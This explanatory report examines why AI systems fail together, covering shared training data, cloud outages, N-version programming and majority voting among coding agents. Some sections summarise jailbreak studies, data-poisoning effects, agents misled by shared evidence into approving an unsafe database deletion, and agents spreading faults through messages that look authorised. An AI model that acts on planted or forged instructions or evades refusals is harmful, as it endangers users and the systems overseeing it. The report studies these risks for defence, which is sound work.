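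How much AI systems share is a poor guide to how often they fail together. In image recognition, models built on one shared base failed together less often than models trained from scratch, contrary to what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suggest that the models trained from scratch all absorbed the quirks of the single collection of celebrity photographs they had seen, while the broader data behind the shared base made the other models less dependent on that collection. For language, joint failures were most common when the shared base was left unchanged. But a method that left 99.92 percent of the base's weights unchanged produced about as many joint failures as one that altered all of them.

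Models trained on the same data can make the same errors even when their architectures differ. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten kinds of image classifier on one scene and found 1,779 pixels that all ten misclassified, almost all of them in two categories. The shared training data could explain this, but so could the difficulty of those pixels.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how pretraining and finetuning affect models' biases. They finetuned each of two pretrained models on both models' sets of example answers, with three random variations of every combination, and tested the results for 32 biases known from human psychology, such as preferring a treatment with "90 percent survival" to one with "10 percent mortality". The models' biases grouped more closely by pretraining than by finetuning, scoring 0.104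 and 0.028 on a clustering measure with a maximum of 1. Both groupings were loose. The two pretrained models also differed in both architecture and data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The most direct test comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer that the model's safety training should prevent. The researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text, then put two copies of each model separately through the same safety training, for a total of 150 models with the same architecture and a billion weights each. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts, then correlated these rates between models.

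| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Using the same data raised the correlation by only 0.03, while using the same run raised it by a further 0.17. Runs on the same data differ in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. Much of what makes a model weak in one place and not another is therefore specific to its training run. A company that buys two differently post-trained versions of one base model loses almost all the benefit of this variation between runs.

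The choice of training data collection accounted for 49 percent of the variation in how often models failed overall, the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the order of the later training examples for 19 percent. A poor collection could therefore raise the failure rate of every model trained on it, even if the models have somewhat different weak points.

Models trained on different collections in separate runs still had very similar weak points, as the bottom row of the table shows. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92 percent as often on a model trained on a different collection. Some of this similarity may come from prompts that defeat almost any model, and some from the shared architecture and safety training. Shared text may also contribute, since two of the collections can differ only in how their makers filtered or mixed the same source. The experiment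 therefore measures the effect of switching between available collections, which may be smaller than the effect of having no text in common. It also tested only small models and one kind of failure, so the result may not hold for factual errors in a large commercial model.

Models don't seem to need identical training data to behave similarly. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' word predictions with simple statistics, such as how often short sequences of words occur, and found that models with different architectures and datasets pass through similar phases during pretraining. Ordinary language has much the same statistics wherever a developer collects it, so models could behave similarly even if their datasets had no documents in common.

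The experiments with false rules and planted documents show that data can cause a particular fault. No experiment has yet measured how much of the correlation between commercial models comes from the data they share.

### What a buyer can find out

Buyers can rarely measure how much two suppliers' training data overlaps. Comparing collections as Alrashed and Orabona did requires the text of both, and public summaries such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's don't give enough detail for that. Open projects such as OLMo 3 allow a full search of their training data, but the findings may not apply to a commercial competitor's data.

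Even an exact figure for the overlap between two training collections could mislead, because the few documents that cause a fault could be in the shared part when the overlap is 1 percent, or outside it when the overlap is 90 percent. The 250 planted documents that affected a 13-billion-weight model were a negligible part of its training text, and the 3,053 stories in OLMo 3's data were fewer than one in a million of its documents.

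It may be easier to find out whether two products come from the same base model. Chang and colleagues used the pattern of refusals on 50 randomly chosen prompts to match a model to the other version from its pretraining run, and picked the right run out of 75 98 percent of the time. A buyer would have fewer known models for comparison, and a supplier's own filters and instructions could disguise the pattern. But for the company with two code reviewers, a close match would be a warning that its second supplier might be reselling the first supplier's model.

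## Shared suppliers, software, evidence and weaknesses

AI systems with nothing in common in their training can still fail together if they rely on the same cloud provider, software library or faulty document. A single input can also mislead many models that have the same weakness, even if they share no supplier or evidence. An outage is obvious within minutes, but an error that leaves every system running can go unnoticed for much longer.

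### Outages and silent changes

When a model supplier has an outage, its customers can switch to a second supplier only if that one is still working. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which belong to competing developers, went down on the same day because they shared cloud infrastructure. A company that kept one of them as a backup for another would have lost access to both.

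Even a modest shared dependency can greatly increase the time that a supplier and its backup are down together. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each supplier's downtime comes from outages at a cloud provider they both use, they are down together for almost nine hours a year.

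A silent change is harder to notice. When a supplier adjusts a model, every product built on it changes but keeps running. If the new version misses a kind of fault that the old one caught, a code-review tool built on it still returns verdicts on time. If two tools use the model, their verdicts will still match, so comparing them won't reveal the missed faults.

The company could look for such changes by giving its reviewer 100 new code changes with known faults every day. Suppose an update raises the miss rate from 10 to 15 percent. Expected misses rise from 10 to 15 a day, but chance alone typically moves the count by about three, so one day's result is weak evidence. Over five days, expected misses rise from 50 to 75, and chance typically moves the total by only about seven. The test can detect the change only if it includes the kind of fault that the new version misses.

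The damage grows until somebody notices. A one-day outage delays a day's reviews. But if an update causes each of a thousand companies to accept one extra faulty change a day, and nobody notices for a month, they will accept 30,000 extra faulty changes.

### How many companies depend on the same suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 118 firms to name their top three outside providers of cloud computing, models and data for the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The three most frequently named providers in each category accounted for 73 percent of mentions for cloud, 44 percent for models and 33 percent for data. Two years earlier, the shares were 18 percent for models and 25 percent for data, while the share for cloud was somewhat higher than 73 percent.

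These percentages count mentions, so a firm that uses a supplier's model for one minor tool counts as much as a bank that relies on it for everything. The model figure may also understate the shared dependence, because model providers listed separately may rent computers from the same cloud company. At the time, an outage would mostly have hit less important work, since firms rated 62 percent of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16 percent as high. But a third of all uses already came from outside suppliers, up from 17 percent in 2022, and the survey is now two years old.

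A panel of experts at the Bank of England expects the use of AI to grow faster than the ability to replace AI providers, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England*.

A shared supplier is only part of the problem, according to *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. The university's announcement of the report, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that seemingly independent systems can have the same underlying weaknesses. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), the report distinguishes concentration, where many organisations depend on one supplier, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where systems without a common supplier fail in the same way because their data, architecture or decision logic are similar. Correlated failures may never appear as a single visible breakdown, and an insurer might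 discover them only as a pattern in claims, complaints and lawsuits against seemingly unconnected companies.

The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it is evidence of what people in the insurance business worry about. It doesn't measure how often AI systems fail together. The experiments on language models are more useful for that.

### Flaws in common software

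AI products also depend on ordinary software, and a single fault in it can disrupt many organizations at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to a program that protects Windows computers, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Although CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

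The CrowdStrike crash shows that one supplier can stop thousands of organisations at once through software that most of their staff never think about. If the company with two code reviewers had run both on machines with CrowdStrike's program, both would have stopped working, even if different developers had trained the models. The crash did not involve AI models, so it is not evidence that they make the same errors.

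The second incident involved PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026, after security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

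Here AI helped find a shared weakness, and no AI system failed because of it. The incident shows that a flaw can exist across much of the web before anyone exploits it, and that precautions alone can interrupt services. A shop that split its customers between two independent chatbots but ran both from one PHP website would still have been exposed through the website.

Faster discovery of flaws also creates a dilemma over how quickly to release updates. According to Teleborsa's account of the Zurich report, AI pushes organisations to update the same systems at the same time. A supplier can normally limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few customers first. But when attackers already know of the flaw being fixed, a gradual release leaves the remaining customers exposed, while rushing the update to all customers at once could cause a failure like CrowdStrike's.

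### Agents that read the same evidence

Companies sometimes let AI agents take a risky action, such as deleting a database, only if several of them approve it. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, point out that the agents may all consult the same monitoring data, document or tool. A fault in one of these sources can affect every agent that uses it, and He and Yu call those agents an epistemic fault domain. The agents in a domain can run on models from different developers, because the fault lies in what they read.

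In one example, an action needs approval from three of five agents, and three of the agents read the same outdated monitoring data. The proposed action is to delete a copy of a database, which is safe only if nobody is using it. Three queries are running, but the monitoring service reports none, so the three agents that rely on it vote to delete. The other two check the network traffic and the database's own status report, see the queries and vote against. The deletion goes ahead by three votes to two.

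He and Yu measure the protection a vote provides by its structural epistemic cut, the smallest number of faults that could together reach enough agents to approve an action. In the example, the cut is one, even though there are five votes. The table shows the cut for several arrangements. It also shows the chance of a wrong deletion if each source independently has a 1% chance of being out of date and every agent believes its own source.

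| Arrangement | Approvals needed | Cut | Chance of a wrong deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents, each with its own source | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five agents, three of them sharing a source | 3 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| The same five, plus two agents with their own sources | 3 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Five agents, three of them sharing a source | 4 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Five agents, two of them sharing a source | 3 | 2 | 1 in 3,400 |

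Adding two well-informed agents doesn't help, because the three misled ones still have enough votes to approve the deletion. He and Yu prove in general that extra voters can never raise the cut when the number of required approvals is fixed. Requiring a fourth approval does help, but it would also block more safe deletions. Moving one agent to a different source, if one exists, would help while blocking fewer of them.

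The cut depends on which faults someone has listed. If two agents query separate services that draw on the same database, a fault in that database misleads both. Finding such a connection cannot raise the cut, so a cut based on incomplete records may be too high. The cut also doesn't account for how likely each fault is. Two unreliable sources can give less protection than one very reliable source, even though their cut is higher.

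He and Yu also simulated votes by three reviewers, where an action needed two approvals. When all three read the same corrupted evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3 percent of the time if they shared one model and 96.8 percent if each used a different one. Three reviewers with the same model but separate evidence approved one 6.7 percent of the time. Because He and Yu programmed the failure rates into the simulation and left out faults in the models themselves, these results don't show that separate evidence matters more than separate models in practice. He and Yu have designed 120 tasks to test this on real models.

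### Eight models with the same corrupted input

Zinner's *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026) did test real models, but on errors in the task itself. This working paper from the website Future Shock follows a larger study of joint failures. It used eight "routes", each a specific model accessed through a specific provider, and 1,677 items that involved arithmetic, constraints, information extraction or tool calls.

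Each item had a pool of corrupted versions. In one condition, all eight routes received the same version. In the other, each route received a version drawn independently from the pool, so some routes could get the same one by chance. A route succeeded only if it flagged the error, identified what was wrong, supplied the correct replacement and returned the repair in the required form. A correct final answer without that repair counted as a failure.

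| | Separate corruptions | Shared corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of routes that failed | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| Items on which at least four routes failed | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| Items on which all eight routes failed | 4.59% | 6.98% |

The number of items that all eight routes failed to repair rose by about 50 percent, from 77 to 117, while the average failure rate hardly changed. The 95 percent interval for the change in the average is −0.12 to 1.45 percentage points, so the average may not have changed. The interval for the change in the share of items that all eight routes failed to repair is 0.95 to 3.82 points. A company that tracked only average performance would probably not notice this increase.

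The routes' failures were far from independent, even with separate corruptions. If eight routes with an average failure rate of 59.23 percent failed independently, they would all fail on at most 1.5 percent of items, a third of the observed figure. Some items were presumably hard for every model, just as some code faults are hard enough that both reviewers tend to miss them.

The study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result. Its plan called for fixed equal weights for each category of item, but the main analysis weighted every item equally. Zinner was also required to check, before collecting data, whether the calibration results projected enough support for the analysis, but did not. In hindsight, the study fails that check. The comparisons in the table came after the main analysis and are not adjusted for how many were made.

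The main analysis measured how strongly failures clustered on the same items. Repair failures clustered 1.13 times as strongly when the corruption was shared (interval 1.06 to 1.20). For failure to notice the error and for wrong final answers, the intervals included no change. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that a shared error concentrates failures, but only on a strict measure of repair.

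### When one agent infects another

A fault can also start in one agent and spread, for example through a shared password or a tool that several agents use. Nagaraj and Lee model this with a random network. Each agent has c links on average, and a compromised agent passes the fault along each link with probability q, so it infects an average of β = cq others.

Suppose each agent has ten links and q is 8 percent, so β is 0.8. Each round of infections is then on average 0.8 times the size of the one before, so the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or five agents, whether the fleet has ten thousand agents or a million.

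If q is 12 percent, β is 1.2 and the outbreak can grow. It may still die out early, but if it takes hold in a large fleet, it reaches a share S of the agents that satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

An agent escapes infection only if none of its links transmits the fault. When a share S of the fleet is infected, an average of βS links would transmit the fault to a given agent, so the agent escapes with probability e^(−βS). The infected share therefore satisfies S = 1 − e^(−βS). For β = 1.2, S is 31 percent, which is also the chance that an outbreak from one random agent takes hold. The threshold is β = 1, where an infected agent infects one other on average.

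A common shock has no such threshold. A faulty update reaches every agent that uses the model, even if the agents have no links to each other. Cutting the agents' exposure to the shock by a third cuts the loss by a third, while cutting q by a third, from 12 to 8 percent, removes the large outbreaks. Using different models can lower q, because an attack written for one may fail on another. Below the threshold, the share of the fleet that an outbreak reaches also becomes negligible as the fleet grows. Above it, an outbreak that takes hold reaches the same share however large the fleet is, so adding agents gives no more protection than it does against a common shock.

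A company that counts only technical links could misjudge whether it is above the threshold for large outbreaks, because an agent can also persuade another to take a harmful action by sending a message that makes it look authorised. If an agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through messages, the total is 1.2, and large outbreaks become possible. This assumes that an agent misled by a message can then spread the fault through both links and messages. If it could only pass on the message, neither route would be strong enough to sustain an outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee see no reason to expect that such messages work on only one model, but how well they carry over to other models remains an open question.

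To tell an outbreak from a common shock, Nagaraj and Lee suggest varying which agents can contact each other. If joint failures become rarer when agents lose contact, at least some of those failures were spreading from agent to agent.

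## Independent versions and majority voting

Running copies of a program on several computers protects against a broken computer, but every copy contains the same mistakes. N-version programming, an idea from 1978, is meant to protect against those mistakes too. Several teams, without talking to each other, write the same program from one specification, the document that states what the program must do. All the versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the answer that most of them give, so if one of three versions is wrong, the other two outvote it.

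Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are independent, two or more fail on about three inputs in a million. With five versions, a majority fails on about one input in a hundred million.

Engineers adopted the method before anyone had properly tested whether the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two early uses. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals, which turned red when the programs disagreed. Two versions can't form a majority, but a disagreement reveals that something is wrong, so a mistake goes unnoticed only if both versions make it.

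### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 were at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition, for example, was whether a set of radar echoes fits inside a circle of a given size. The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults.

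All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. For each input, Knight and Leveson compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A single wrong result counted as a failure on that input. Six programs never failed, and even the worst, with 9,656 failures, was right on more than 99 percent of the inputs.

The versions' separate failure rates can be used to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input by chance. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the expected number of these shared failures as 127, but the actual number was 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99 percent level. Two of the inputs each caused eight versions to fail.

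The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they are unlikely to have come only from habits that students at one university picked up from their teachers. One fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies beyond them. More than one student forgot one of these cases. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

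About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone. They did not blame the specification, because they had corrected the ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed. They also suggested that compilers and tests catch the faults peculiar to one program more easily, leaving the shared ones. If that is right, further testing could make each version more reliable while making the remaining failures less independent.

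Voting still helped a great deal. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the same data to calculate how often every possible group of three versions would have failed. On average, a single version failed on 698 inputs in a million and a vote among three failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

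The size of the gain from majority voting is hard to predict. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the four worst versions from the data, the gain fell from 19-fold to sevenfold, but it rose again as they removed more. In a second experiment, with 20 versions tested under six conditions, the gain ranged from twofold to 64-fold and was smallest where the versions were most reliable. A company with a fixed budget therefore can't assume that three ordinary versions will be more reliable than one version that gets the whole budget.

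### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that teams can work in complete isolation and still produce versions that fail together. Let q(x) be the chance that a random version fails on input x, where "random" means drawn from all the programs that people might write to the specification. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their versions fail on x is q(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

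chance that both fail = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure that independence would predict. A variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least that often. They match the prediction only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that on 1 percent of inputs half of all versions fail, and on the rest none do. A version chosen at random then has a 0.5 percent chance of failing on a random input. If two such versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of inputs. In fact both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 of inputs, a hundred times as many. The same formula applies to the code reviewers that each miss half of the hard faults.

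Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the result by noting that if the first version fails, the input is probably hard, so the second version is more likely to fail too. In the example, the first failure makes it certain that the input is hard, which raises the second version's chance of failing from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

Whether a vote helps depends on how many versions fail on the hard inputs. The table shows the percentage of all inputs on which the vote fails when 1 percent of inputs are hard.

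| Versions that fail on a hard input | One version | Vote of three | Vote of five | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

If most versions get an input wrong, adding voters makes the outcome worse. If only a minority do, adding enough voters removes the failure, but this can take many versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on two inputs in ten thousand, and no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail. Getting the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

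A vote can therefore do better than the effective number of systems suggests. In the 40 percent row, that number cannot exceed about 2.5, yet a vote among very many versions makes no errors. This is possible because a majority vote is correct whenever more than half the versions are right, whereas the effective number measures how much averaging reduces the variation in a total.

A company can't use the theory to work out how reliable its own three versions are. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), estimating q(x) would take a large number of independently written versions, which no ordinary project has. The formula also describes the average over all pairs that teams might have produced, so two particular versions can fail on entirely different inputs or on exactly the same ones.

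### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws from the same population of possible programs. A project manager can change that by having the teams use different programming languages or different ways of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. If a version built by method A fails on input x with chance a(x), and one built by method B with chance b(x), then

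chance that both fail = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence would predict.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method, meaning that half of the versions it produces fail on any given hard input and none fail on the other inputs. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the joint failure rate for one version from each is 0.0025, as before. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the rate is 0.00125. If they share none, the two versions never fail together, whereas versions that failed independently at the same individual rates would both fail on 0.000025 of inputs.

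Mixing the methods helps on average, even when the covariance is positive. The product ab is never larger than the average of a² and b², so the two versions in a mixed pair fail together no more often than those in AA and BB pairs do on average. If A is known to be much better than B, two A versions may still be the best choice.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in their review that the advantage doesn't always carry over to a vote among three versions. Suppose three groups of inputs each make up 0.5 percent of the total. Versions built by method A always fail on the first and second groups, those built by B on the second and third, and those built by C on the first and third. Every version then fails on 1 percent of inputs, and so does a majority vote among three versions built by method A. But a vote among one version from each method fails on 1.5 percent, because two of the three versions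 are wrong in every group.

There is little evidence that real methods have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two experiments. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in the other experiment, which used deliberately planted errors and which the review calls rather contrived. Managers also seldom know which inputs a method handles badly until they have several finished programs to compare.

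### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost, but AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agent systems, which write and test programs with little human help. Between them, the systems used 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and each model wrote one program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

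Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was a mistake in checking two of the 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

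Changing the programming language or the agent system did little to prevent shared failures. Versions in each of the three languages failed together on 419 inputs. Among pairs in which both versions had failures, 65 percent of those from the same agent system (34 of 52) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of those from different systems (87 of 158).

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three among the 48 versions. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a vote, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. All these figures fit a simple pattern. Eighteen versions fail on the same 419 inputs, two others fail together on a different ten, and every other failure affects one version at a time. The result of a vote then depends only on which versions are in the group:

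| Members of the group | Number of groups | Inputs on which the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the 18 | 5,406 | 419 |
| Both of the other two | 46 | 10 |
| Any other combination | 11,844 | 0 |

The averages over these 17,296 groups match the published 130.99, and 11,844 is the number of groups in which Ron and colleagues found no failures.

The worst version, one of the 18, has the shared fault and also fails on about 10,050 inputs that every other version gets right. In any group of three, the other two members outvote it on all of those inputs. On the 419 shared inputs, the vote fails only if a second member has the same fault. The two wrong versions then outvote the correct one, and the vote does as badly on those inputs as either of them would alone.

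Voting was therefore very effective against failures peculiar to one version but weak against the shared one. The shared fault is present in 37.5 percent of versions, and it causes the vote to fail in 31 percent of three-version groups. It would do so in about 27 percent of five-version groups. A vote among all 48 versions would be right on every input, since 30 of them don't have the fault, but it would be wrong on all 419 if seven more versions had it.

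For this problem, choosing the right supplier would have worked better than voting. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs, so any three of them would have voted correctly on every input, even though they came from one agent system. But a buyer could hardly have known in advance to choose Codex, because all 48 programs had passed their acceptance tests, and a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8 percent chance of showing up in 200 tests.

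The experiment doesn't settle whether agents or people write more reliable programs. The agents' programs mostly failed less often than the students', but Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers also found much lower error rates than in 1986, which suggests that using students raised the 1986 rate. Knight and Leveson printed the specification with their paper, so the models may have trained on discussions of the problem or solutions to it.

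### Beyond one problem and one specification

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages, so their results depend less on any single program that might happen to contain an unusually tempting mistake. Voting among five versions raised the average share of problems solved without any error from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Voting among three versions gave 43 percent of that improvement. When all the versions came from one model, the figure was below 30 percent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

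The shortfall reflects differences in test difficulty as well as the models' shared habits. Nogueira and colleagues' calculation for independent failures treats all tests of a program as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's theory implies that versions will do worse than this calculation predicts whenever some tests are harder than others. The problems came from programming contests, which state precisely what counts as a correct answer. Companies often give developers vaguer instructions, which leave more room for shared misunderstandings.

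It is still unclear how much the specification contributes to shared failures. Shape of Code says people often raise the possibility, but its author knows of no published study of it. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis of the circle mistake doesn't support this, because the condition is clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. Their analysis of an angle comparison supports it better, because they found that the specification allows two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in the program.

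The two methods differ because of a function that every programmer had to use. Two correct programs can produce slightly different numbers through rounding, which a voter could count as a disagreement. To prevent this, Knight and Leveson gave the students a function that compares numbers to a limited precision, and Ron and colleagues gave the agents the same function. It helped create a shared fault, because four of the students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't always true at that precision.

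Neither experiment could detect a mistake in the specification, because the program that supplied the correct answers followed the same specification. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes more generally that such a mistake passes every check of the program against the specification. If a company's specification says nothing about storing passwords securely, three agents may all store them insecurely, and voting will not expose the flaw because all three agree.

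One remedy is to write the specification twice. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language, then compared them mathematically before programming began. The comparison exposed errors while they were still easy to correct, though both specifications could omit something nobody had thought of. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers, and those conversations were an important way of catching mistakes in the requirements.

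## How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers usually look for shared mistakes by comparing many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Public leaderboards already store these answers for hundreds of models. The results depend on how researchers define a shared mistake and how much agreement they would expect from models with nothing in common.

### Four measures on ten questions

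Suppose five models answer ten questions with four options each, and the correct answer is always A.

| Question | First model | Second model | Three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | A | A, A, A |
| 6 | B | A | A, A, A |
| 7 | A | D | A, A, A |
| 8 | B | B | B, B, B |
| 9 | C | C | C, C, C |
| 10 | B | D | B, C, D |

The first two models each get six questions right. Both are wrong on questions 8, 9 and 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 and 9.

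The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Here they do so two thirds of the time, compared with one third if each picked a wrong option at random. The measure leaves out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. But it doesn't reflect how often both models are wrong, so it would still be two thirds if these were their only joint mistakes in a thousand questions.

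Error consistency measures whether two models fail on the same questions. The pair is either both right or both wrong on eight questions out of ten. Independent models with the same accuracy would both be right on 36 percent of questions (0.6 × 0.6) and both wrong on 16 percent, which makes 52 percent. Error consistency is the excess over that figure, divided by the largest possible excess:

(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

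This corrects for accuracy, but it counts question 10 as agreement even though the two models gave different wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that treats different wrong answers as disagreement. The pair gives the same answer on seven questions. Independent models would agree on the correct option 36 percent of the time and on the same wrong option 5.3 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 / 3), so the score is

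(0.70 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) = 0.49

The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that models assign to the options. If one model gives A 51 percent and B 49 percent, and another gives the reverse, their top answers differ, but CAPA scores them much like two models that both lean slightly towards A.

CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. On question 8 every other model also chose B, so the pair's agreement on B is hardly surprising. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for such differences one question at a time in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They start with the questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong and count how often both give the same wrong answer. For this pair, that happens on two of five questions, or 40 percent. If the models failed independently, both would be wrong on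 25 percent of such questions (0.16/0.64).

The other models' answers then show how often two wrong answers would match anyway. Any two wrong answers from the other three models match on questions 8 and 9 and differ on question 10, so the average is two thirds. The expected score is 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.17, and the corrected score is

(0.40 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.28

If wrong answers matched only a third of the time, as they would by chance, the corrected score would be 0.35.

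| Measure | Score in the example | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.67 (0.33 by chance) | Agreement on correct answers |
| Error consistency | 0.58 | Each model's accuracy |
| CAPA | 0.49 | Accuracy and the number of options |
| Tieman and Markou's score | 0.28 | Accuracy and tempting wrong options |

The last three measures calculate the expected rate of joint failure from the models' overall accuracy, as if every question were equally hard. Tieman and Markou's correction changes how often two wrong answers are expected to match, but not how often both models are expected to be wrong.

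### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied the first measure to two leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the figure was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

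Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. By the paper's estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agree on wrong answers more often than two average models do, by 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 points on Helm.

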